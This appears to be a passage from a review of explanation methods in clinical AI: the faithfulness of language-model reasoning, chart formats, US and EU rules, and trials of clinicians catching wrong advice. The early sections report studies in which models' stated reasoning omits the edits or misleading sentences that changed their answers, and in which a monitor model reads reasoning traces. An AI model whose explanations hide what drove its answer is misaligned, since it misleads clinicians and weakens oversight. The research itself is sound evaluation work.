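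*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each supported by a quotation from the question. Blanking out one quotation at a time changed the answer in only about 10% of cases.

The other 90% may still be true, because removing one finding at a time misses any finding that another could replace, as with the trauma model for coagulopathy. Afolabi and colleagues also argue that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. GPT-5 started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by two points, so the deletions harmed more answers than they improved.

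Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models and found that 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. They interpret this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that low-confidence answers change easily, whatever the researcher removes, and are also more often wrong.

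### Changing or adding a clue

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details instead of deleting them. They turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", swapped "mild" with "severe", and altered the patient's age or sex. Then they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the results were:

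| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%, but two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after nearly all of these edits, and good reasoning can skip a detail that makes no difference. The 16.6% seems more serious. The models ran without random sampling, so the edit itself must have changed the answer, yet the reasoning didn't mention it. This omission occurred in about 85% of the cases where the answer changed, although two models account for roughly half of them.

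Deleting or altering the written steps also barely affected accuracy. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative" because it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. Most of the 11 models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for today's leading systems.

Changing a clue that decides the diagnosis would be more revealing. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists one benchmark built from pairs of cases that differ in such a clue, but that benchmark covers only one specialty and uses short vignettes.

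Misleading context is a practical worry because a wrong diagnosis can pass from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions. GPT-5.4 chose the suggested wrong answer 21% of the time when the sentence gave invented evidence, and 49% of the time when it only asserted that the answer was right. The assertion had almost no effect when it came from a patient.

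The researchers checked whether responses to 1,153 of the questions disclosed the misleading sentence. GPT-5.4's visible response left out the assertion 87% of the time, and 61% of the responses that left it out gave the wrong answer. Reasoning traces, the longer working text that some models produce before they respond, omitted the misleading sentence in 2% to 19% of cases, depending on the model and the type of sentence. A language model that monitored an open model's traces caught 78% of the corrupted decisions, compared with at most 32% from any model's visible responses. The companies behind the leading models withhold the full traces, so clinicians usually see the less informative visible responses.

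Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation omitting a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text leaves things out. When they attributed a hint to a professor and drew 16 explanations per question from one small model, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint rose to almost 90%. It stayed below 50% for two other models, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in formatting. The distinction is fair, but a clinician reads only one explanation, and if it omits the decisive influence, it doesn't matter much whether the explanation is called incomplete or unfaithful.

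### Rewording the case

Free text is another source of deviation, besides repeated tests and filled-in values, because two doctors can describe the same patient in different words. Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each exam question three times without changing the clinical details. The weakest model gave its original answer to 49% of the paraphrases, and the best to 90%. One model changed its answer after a single paraphrase of a question about a newborn with a heart defect and cleft palate.

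The stated reasons varied between runs of the same question. Over ten runs, the lists of key concepts had an average overlap of 0.03 to 0.13. For comparison, two five-item lists that share one item score 0.11. Some of this variation may come from different wording for the same concept, because the full reasoning texts were much more alike.

Accuracy scores can hide these changes. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers, but accuracy stayed about the same, presumably because gains and losses cancelled out. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested rewrites of patients' messages, such as changing "I have" to "I might have". Some rewrites changed a model's advice on care even though the majority view among physicians stayed the same.

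A language model that describes attributions is safer here, because a separate model makes the prediction and the wording of the prompt doesn't affect it. Any instability in the attributions can still carry over into the text.

### Readable and convincing prose

Both uses do well on natural representation because the output is already in clinical language. It is less clear that they meet the simplicity requirement, since "raised the risk" could mean an increase of one point or ten, and a paragraph takes longer to scan than a chart with three bars. Health professionals in the scoping review of hospital systems wanted critical data in tables or graphs rather than paragraphs.

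Language models excel at writing plausible explanations, so plausibility is a poor guide to whether their answers are correct. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on blood cancer cases in which they had to request the data they needed. The reasoning passed a quality threshold 91% of the time, but its quality scores didn't track accuracy, and the best model was right in 68% of cases.

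*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) seems to contradict this because it found a correlation of 0.85 between reasoning and diagnosis scores. But the model's reasoning scored well only if it closely matched an expert panel's, which is hard to do with the wrong diagnosis. A clinician at the bedside has no panel's reasoning to compare with the model's.

Language models can also be used to justify diagnoses that somebody else made. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) used GPT-3.5 to explain why patients' complaints fitted their recorded diagnoses. Three doctors each accepted more diagnoses with the explanations than without them; one accepted 455 instead of 414. For the diagnoses that all three accepted, at least one doctor found errors in 30% of the explanations, and at least two found errors in 5%. Some explanations included symptoms that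 the patient had not reported.

### Checking claims and citations

One reply is that a clinician doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. Doctors can't see a colleague's thinking either, and they judge the colleague's argument by checking it. On this view, a language model's explanation is an argument to verify rather than a report of how the model reached its answer.

This works well for facts in the record. Anyone with access to the drug chart could have spotted the false dobutamine claim in seconds. Medical claims take longer to check, and citations help less than they appear to. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, a 2026 benchmark study, reports two earlier results. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search. In 2026, van Dort and Heuss found that whether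 a model attaches a citation is separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

If each statement independently has a 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with five statements has a 17% chance of being fully supported. Newer systems may do better, but a clinician would still have to open the sources to know whether they support a given answer.

An explanation can cite its source accurately and still be wrong, because the source itself may be wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the treatment in medical evidence with a different one, sometimes a toxic one, and gave the altered evidence to language models. The models answered much as they had with the original evidence, and some defended their answers with plausible explanations.

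Checking an explanation also covers only the claims it states. If a model repeats a wrong diagnosis from an old note and justifies it with a fever the patient does have and a guideline that does exist, both claims will pass, and nothing will prompt the clinician to look at the old note. A useful safeguard would be to ask the model for evidence against the diagnosis as well, and for the source of any diagnosis it took from the record. A randomized radiology experiment has tested whether doctors catch wrong advice when they read such explanations.

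## How format affects understanding and reported trust

People can find an explanation clear and still misread it. Asking clinicians whether they understood a chart may therefore lead to a different conclusion from testing what they think it means.

### Understanding, preference and trust

Measured comprehension is whether people can answer factual questions about an explanation, such as what a bar's percentage stands for. Perceived comprehension is how well they say they understood it, usually on a numerical scale. Researchers measure preference by asking people to choose or rank formats, and reported trust by asking how much they would trust the explanation or the system. Reliance, which is distinct from all of these, is how closely a clinician's decision follows the advice.

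Clinicians can prefer an explanation format without fully understanding it. The German clinicians interviewed by Haas and colleagues preferred the SHAP chart, although almost half were unsure what its values meant. After a short explanation, most of them called the chart intuitive, which reflects how well they felt they understood it.

### One patient, three displays

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of comprehension for QCancer, a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. In an earlier study, showing family doctors a chart of the model's weights did not increase their trust in QCancer or their use of it, possibly because they found the chart hard to understand.

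The new study compared a SHAP chart, a removal chart, and a list of sentences giving the same results as the removal chart. The removal chart shows the effect of setting one feature at a time back to a baseline value. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old of the patient's sex.

One of the invented patients is a 65-year-old woman who smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She has had indigestion for a month, finds it hard to swallow and has lost her appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of stomach or gullet cancer at 31.9%. The removal effects below come from the study, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

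| Feature | Baseline | Removal effect (points) | Risk without it | Feature multiplies risk by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | None | +30.8 | 1.1% | 29 |
| Age 65 | 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% | 10 |
| Indigestion | None | +22.1 | 9.8% | 3.3 |
| Heavy smoking | Non-smoker | +17.7 | 14.2% | 2.2 |
| Loss of appetite | None | +11.3 | 20.6% | 1.5 |
| BMI 30.6 | 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% | 0.94 |
| Sum | | +108.4 | | |

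The effects sum to more than three times her risk because each feature roughly multiplies the risk. Removing a feature that multiplies it by 10 takes away 90% of the risk, and removing one that multiplies it by 29 takes away 97%. Both calculations start from the same 31.9%, so most of that risk is counted towards both features. The same double counting occurred in the earlier example with two features, but here there are six.

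If the factors multiplied exactly, a woman with all six features at baseline would have a risk of about 0.01%, so the total to explain is almost exactly 31.9 points. The SHAP bars add up to that total because the patient differs from the baseline only in these six features.

A reader who adds the removal effects of difficulty swallowing and age would get 59.5 points, which implies that the patient's risk without them would be −28%, and might reasonably decide that the tool is broken. A reader who treats the effects as shares of a whole would attribute 28% of the risk (30.8 out of 108.4) to difficulty swallowing, although removing that symptom alone would eliminate 97% of the risk. Each number in the table correctly shows what would happen if only that factor were different, but the numbers are not portions of a total.

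The sentences can also be misread. One says that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". Readers would ordinarily take this as a relative increase, from 24.4% to 31.9%, but the risk actually started at 1.1%. Writing "from 1.1% to 31.9%" would avoid both this misreading and the temptation to add.

### Results for the public and for medical students

The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half of each group also saw removal charts, and the other half saw removal sentences. Each person saw both of their formats twice, once for a low-risk patient and once for a high-risk one, and rated their understanding and trust from 0 to 10.

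On a new page, they then picked the best of four descriptions of what a feature's percentage meant. One wrong option was "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", which is the misreading that leads people to add the removal effects up. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Converted from odds, the estimated rates of correct answers were:

| | SHAP | Removal (chart or sentences) |
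|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% | 24% |
| Medical students | 24% | 39% |

Only the students' 39% was reliably better than guessing, and neither group did significantly better with one method than with the other. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students had correctly named the most important feature at least three times out of four, which they could do by finding the longest bar without knowing what its length meant.

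Rago and colleagues think the test may have been too hard. The correct description of SHAP was abstract ("a representative importance… based on different configurations of values for other features"), but the correct description of a removal effect was one plain sentence that closely matched the instructions participants had just read.

With the chart and sentence formats combined, both groups reported understanding and trusting the removal explanations more than the SHAP charts, by about half a point out of ten. The next table separates the formats. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

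| Difference in rating (0–10 scale) | Understanding: public | Understanding: students | Trust: public | Trust: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal chart minus SHAP chart | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.57* |
| Removal sentences minus SHAP chart | 0.80* | 0.67* | 0.46* | 0.23 |
| Removal sentences minus removal chart | 1.06* | −0.09 | 0.36 | −0.37 |

(The last figure is positive in the published regression table, but the group means show that students trusted the chart slightly more. The students' mean trust in SHAP charts also looks like a misprint, since it is the highest of the three while the text calls it the lowest. The table therefore relies on the regression results.)

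Rago and colleagues conclude that format, rather than content, is often the critical factor. Their results support this well for the public's sense of understanding. Sentences scored one point higher than a chart with identical content, while the two charts scored the same even though their content differed.

The case is weaker elsewhere. Only the bottom row compares formats with the same content, and just one of its four differences is significant. The students trusted the removal chart more than the SHAP chart, but this is an effect of content. In the middle row, both content and format differ, because the researchers thought SHAP was too complicated to put into sentences and left out a text version. The table also has twelve comparisons, so one of the borderline results could easily be due to chance.

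Other studies don't show a general preference for text. Rago and colleagues cite one in which lay people preferred visual explanations but misread them more often than written ones. Clinicians may want both charts and text. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 63 clinicians saw predictions of how much blood a patient would need during chest surgery. They rated trust, satisfaction and acceptance higher when a SHAP chart came with a clinical explanation than when they saw the chart alone or only the prediction. The clinical explanation also added information, so the higher ratings aren't purely an effect of format either.

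### Trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests format more cleanly, because its four displays rearranged the same information. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 simulated patients with lung disease. They read each case for up to 90 seconds, saw a conversational AI system's diagnosis and explanation, and then chose among three diagnoses. The system made more mistakes in half of the blocks.

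The error counts below follow from the published accuracy rates. Mental load is the score on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt.

| Format | Wrong diagnoses (of 220) | Seconds per case | Mental load | Trust (1–5) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 93 | 6.87 | 4.05 | 5 |
| Flowchart | 10 | 106 | 8.35 | 3.53 | 2 |
| Table | 7 | 88 | 7.34 | 3.02 | 3 |
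| Highlighted text | 8 | 92 | 7.92 | 4.17 | 8 |

Four of the clinicians had no favourite.

The format made no detectable difference to accuracy, but the experiment was very unlikely to detect one because there were only 31 errors in 880 diagnoses. Even a format that prevented a third of them would have changed the total by only about ten. Chu and colleagues advise caution about this result because the cases were fairly easy and had only three possible answers.

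The decision tree was the least demanding format. Highlighted text was the second most demanding, but it was also the most trusted and the most popular. The researchers had predicted that it would get the lowest trust. Clinicians who preferred it said it was familiar from other AI systems and kept the whole case in view. Familiarity is a good reason to like a format, but it isn't evidence that the diagnosis is right.

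The lead in trust over the decision tree was also tiny, at 0.12 points on a five-point scale. How often the system was right mattered far more. Average trust was 4.66 for the more reliable version and 2.72 for the less reliable one. (The spread reported for the 4.66 is so large that nearly every score would have to be a 1 or a 5, so something may be wrong with the trust figures.)

Reliability also changed which format was quickest. With the more reliable system, clinicians were fastest with the decision tree, at 79 seconds per case. With the less reliable system, they took 107 seconds with the tree, longer than with the table (91) or highlighted text (96). Chu and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent the extra time checking the advice, which would be an advantage of the tree, but the experiment didn't record how they spent it.

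Decision trees did less well when compared with a bar chart. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians in Pavia reviewed past COVID-19 patients and predictions of whether each needed a hospital bed. Every case came with a SHAP bar chart and a small decision tree, which both explained the same black-box model, and a Bayesian network that made its own prediction. The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how intuitive it was to understand and how much it helped them decide.

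SHAP got the highest ratings on both questions, and the network got the lowest. Two of the clinicians thought aloud as they worked. They spent 17 seconds on a typical SHAP chart, 20 to 30 seconds on the network and more than 30 seconds on the tree.

Preference depended on specialty. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP for 72% of cases. Emergency doctors chose it for 44% and the tree for 36%, and one of them said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. Two clinicians rated each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement about any explanation. An average rating may therefore poorly predict what a particular doctor will find clear.

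The comparison is a little unfair to the Bayesian network, which explained a different model from the other two. Bergomi and colleagues also suspect that their training video didn't prepare people for it. The high ratings for SHAP aren't entirely reassuring, because the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong.

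High ratings can even accompany worse performance. Gambetti and colleagues describe a 2024 neurology experiment by Gombolay and others that compared decision trees, similar cases, probability scores, feature importance and several other kinds of explanation. Clinicians found decision trees the most explainable, but those who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse. This association doesn't show that clear explanations caused the errors, but it does make perceived clarity a poor substitute for testing how well clinicians perform.

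### Explanations written as arguments

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, varied the explanations' content but kept their format fixed. They presented the output of standard explanation methods as short written arguments about patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a seizure with a psychological cause.

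- An attribution argument named two features that supported the diagnosis.
- A counterfactual argument said which features would have pointed to each of the other diagnoses.
- An exclusion argument said which features ruled those diagnoses out.

Eight epilepsy specialists read ten real cases and rated the arguments from 1 to 5. They found the attribution arguments the most comprehensible and plausible. They thought the other two kinds were less complete, even though those also covered the alternative diagnoses. Most would not have used any of the three kinds to explain a case to a colleague.

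Attribution arguments were plausible partly because the software filtered their features. If one of LIME's top features wasn't on a list that medical experts had drawn up for the diagnosis, the software replaced it with a less important feature that was. An attribution argument could therefore omit the feature with the most influence on the model. The paper describes this replacement only for attribution arguments, so it may account for some of their lead.

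The specialists had also written their own explanations before they saw the software's. They often ruled out other diagnoses, as the exclusion arguments did, but they gave those arguments low scores. In interviews they said they weren't told how reliable the explanations were or how certain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for every patient, whether the case was simple or ambiguous. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that the arguments need to be more specific to the case. This seems right, and changing the sentence pattern alone wouldn't make them more specific.

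### Similar patients as an explanation

Some systems explain a prediction by showing past patients who resemble the current one. This seems natural for doctors, who often reason from earlier cases. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, tested this approach with ten oncologists in Madrid, using a model that predicts whether lung cancer will return. The oncologists saw a relapse risk of 61% on its own, then the same risk with a few influential past patients and their characteristics, and said what they were thinking as they looked.

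Seven of the ten found the system confusing or misleading when it showed examples, and only three understood how the examples were supposed to explain the score. Some thought the system had compared their patient with only the two or three people shown. The screen showed that the prediction drew on more than 1,000 patients, but the examples were far more prominent. Another oncologist rejected a prediction because the example patient had received different treatment and surgery.

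This confusion is understandable because the examples show which past patients the model treats as relevant but not which characteristics matter. Several oncologists asked to see those characteristics and how the risk would change under different treatments. Six oncologists couldn't see the system fitting into their working day, although four of them said they would use it if the system changed.

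Although others disliked the display, one oncologist found everything clearer once the examples appeared, and few people had been satisfied with the score alone. Most of the oncologists were also thinking aloud in a second language while using an unfamiliar screen, which would make any explanation harder to follow.

A rating scale might have recorded low clarity without revealing the mistaken belief behind it. According to Anjara and colleagues, these sessions of under 20 minutes produced more useful information than several months of meetings with clinicians about what the system should include.

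### How strong the evidence is

Two systematic reviews suggest that these studies are typical, including in their weaknesses. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those 21 listed this as a limitation. In Gambetti and colleagues' review of 31 evaluations of clinical systems, the median sample was about 16 participants, and only nine evaluations had at least 30.

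Evidence about format is limited. Sixty-eight of the 82 studies used a single format, most often a picture that users couldn't interact with, and only four explicitly compared different explanation methods. A study of one format can show that people like it, but not whether they prefer it to others.

Most researchers also ask people how well they understand instead of testing their understanding. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 33 studies that assessed understanding, and only two used questionnaires to find out how people thought the system worked. The radiotherapy display study, in which people rated their own understanding, is typical.

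The review also reports that about 30 studies measured trust and only two measured reliance, which it defines as willingness to hand control to the machine. It counts changes of decision after seeing the advice separately, and ten more studies measured either those changes or agreement with the system. Even with these included, self-reports outnumber observations of behaviour, and they may not predict it. Rago and colleagues cite a study that found no correlation between how well people said they understood explanations and how much the explanations affected what they did.

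The cases are artificial too. Rago and colleagues used invented patients, and Chu and colleagues used simulated ones. The patients in Pavia and in the epilepsy study were real, but their doctors had already treated them. The oncologists in Madrid saw two static screens. Most of the studies in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review tested a prototype on a single occasion. A single session probably favours familiar formats, because it can't show whether a clinician would learn to read a Bayesian network or a set of similar patients in a week of use.

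Gambetti and colleagues classify clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 of their 31 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. These labels are imprecise, since one of the "neutral" studies found that practitioners thought SHAP explanations too complex and preferred simpler charts of patient data. The review also included only papers from leading conferences and journals. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) summarizes a different review, by Rosenbacke and others, which had mixed results. Explanations increased clinicians' trust when they were clear, short and clinically relevant, but had no effect or reduced it when they were confusing or demanding.

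Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers who can't recruit many clinicians to study a few in depth instead of running a small quantitative study. In the Madrid sessions, for example, researchers learned from ten oncologists that people may think a prediction rests on two or three patients, but they couldn't tell how common such confusion is, since seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

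## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice

Regulators in the United States and the European Union rely on clinicians to notice when decision support software is wrong, and assume that they can if developers give them the right information.

### The US and EU rules

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption's four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a test result. It must support the clinician's judgment rather than replace it. It must also let the clinician "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely mainly on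 the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, which patients' data they used and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, names the practice guideline behind them and shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria, so a doctor can check the list against the guideline. A doctor can check much less of a SHAP chart, because no guideline lists how many points of risk a creatinine result should add.

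This kind of review takes time, so the FDA doesn't consider software for urgent, critical decisions to meet the fourth condition. It warns that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The guidance is somewhat looser than the 2022 version. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, a summary of the software's approach now only has to be detailed enough for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation.

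Software that fails a condition can still be used in hospitals, but the FDA regulates it as a device. This includes all software that analyses scans, however good its explanations are.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation.

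These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group.

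### Better decisions and greater agreement

Over-reliance means following wrong advice. *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) calls the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, self-reliance. In that study, more detailed explanations led to over-reliance and less detailed ones to self-reliance. The study had only eight participants, none of them specialists in the balance disorders they were diagnosing, but it still shows why researchers need to count both errors.

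Average accuracy can hide a change in how often clinicians reject right advice or how often they reject wrong advice. Suppose the advice is right for 80 of 100 patients. Suppose also that clinicians who reject right advice get the diagnosis wrong, and that those who reject wrong advice find the right diagnosis half the time.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct diagnoses | Correct diagnoses if advice is right for only 60 |
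|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 74 | 63 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 78 | 61 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 70 |

With the persuasive explanation, clinicians follow twice as many wrong recommendations, but they also follow more of the right ones, so accuracy rises by four points. In the last column, the system is less accurate, as it might be at a new hospital. Clinicians still follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, and the persuasive explanation now does harm.

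If an experiment reports only accuracy with a good system, readers can't distinguish the cases in the second and third rows. Researchers need to report separately what clinicians did when the advice was wrong.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did report this. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to four groups. All of them diagnosed the same 20 patients from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed their answers instead of choosing from a list.

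One group had no help, and each of the other three saw a different version of GPT-4's advice. The plain version gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The ranked version listed five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short reason for each. The third version gave step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in.

| Advice | Radiologists | Advice correct | Change in accuracy compared with no help (points) | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
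|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | | | |
| Plain diagnosis | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

(The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns give ranges where Spitzer and colleagues reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. For the ranked list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.)

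Radiologists did clearly better with step-by-step reasoning than with no help. They also did 7.2 points better with it than with the plain diagnosis, and 9.7 points better than with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors.

The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who read the reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Most of the reasoning group's 7.2-point advantage over the plain-diagnosis group came from patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. Correct answers that agreed with GPT-4 made up at least 73% of all answers in the reasoning group (91% of 80%) and at most 68% in the plain group (90% of 75%), a difference of at least 5 points. This is partly because GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 patients correctly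 when it reasoned step by step.

Radiologists can also reject wrong advice without finding the right diagnosis. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the reasoning group must have scored below 80%. If at least 73 percentage points of that score came from agreeing with correct advice, the group correctly diagnosed fewer than four in ten of the patients GPT-4 misdiagnosed, although it rejected GPT-4's diagnosis for seven in ten of them.

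When the advice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering anything else. This is plausible, and worrying because doctors are trained to think in lists of alternatives. But the first diagnosis on the list was wrong for seven patients and the step-by-step diagnosis for four, so the comparison involves different patients. Some of the seven may have had scans that radiologists would misread in the same way without any advice. The experiment didn't record what radiologists thought before they saw the advice, so it can't show how many changed their minds.

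### How far the radiology result holds up

The three kinds of advice were not equally accurate, so Spitzer and colleagues ran a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The reasoning group still did better than the other two groups that received advice.

A stricter analysis included only patients for whom the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in this analysis. The ranked-list group, whose format looked worst in the main analysis, scored 95.8%, slightly higher than the reasoning group at 94.0%. The paper gives both 89.6% and 77.6% for the plain group, but 77.6% is also the figure for the group without help, so 89.6% is probably right.

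The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight patients, too few to show that the formats are equivalent. Spitzer and colleagues also object that the restriction excludes the patients for whom GPT-4's support made more difference. It does, but some of that difference came from the accuracy of the advice, and the check was meant to remove the effect of accuracy.

After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the reasoning group still clearly beat the group without help, but its advantages over the groups given the plain diagnosis (p = 0.081) and the ranked list (p = 0.325) were no longer significant.

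The experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases, which could change how radiologists read its reasoning. Radiologists have good reason to stay alert when every fourth or fifth answer is wrong, but they may stop reading the steps when only one in fifty is. Better advice would still help most patients, though the GPT-4 results can't show whether radiologists would catch the remaining errors.

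### A deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians, who were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease.

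The advice came from an ordinary model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others, such as a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see a heat map with the advice. When the model was biased, the map highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which should have revealed the bias.

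| | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points above baseline | 4.4 points above baseline |
| Biased model | 11.3 points below baseline | 9.1 points below baseline |

The baseline without advice was 73%. Heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped a little or not at all, and even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than with no advice.

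Most participants did not know beforehand that AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who isn't looking for bias may see a heat map highlight an irrelevant part of the chest and assume that the map is merely imprecise. That would be a reasonable assumption, because heat maps locate even correct findings poorly.

### Written reasons and heat maps on the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found that heat maps did better next to written explanations. The researchers recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 under each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The researchers selected the cases so the advice was right 70% of the time.

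A model trained on sentences from real radiology reports generated each written explanation to fit a finding the system had already predicted. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings measure how accurately the explanations describe the X-ray, not how faithfully they reflect the system's reasoning.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants liked the written explanations best and believed the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

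Participants were most misled by wrong advice with a largely correct written explanation, which made them about 10 points more likely to agree than if they had seen no explanation. This can easily happen. Suppose a system wrongly suggests pneumonia and writes that there is a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. A doctor who checks will find the patch, but a partly collapsed lung can cause the same patch, and the explanation gives no reason to prefer pneumonia.

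When the advice was right but the explanation contained many errors, participants given written explanations did 6.6 points better than those given heat maps. As with the persuasive explanation in the earlier example, participants given text agreed with the system more often whether or not its advice was right. They agreed 67.3% of the time overall, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

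Kayser and colleagues call the combination of text and heat map the most useful format. It raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone, but only when right advice came with a mostly correct explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the advice, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). A clinician doesn't know in advance which kind of case they have.

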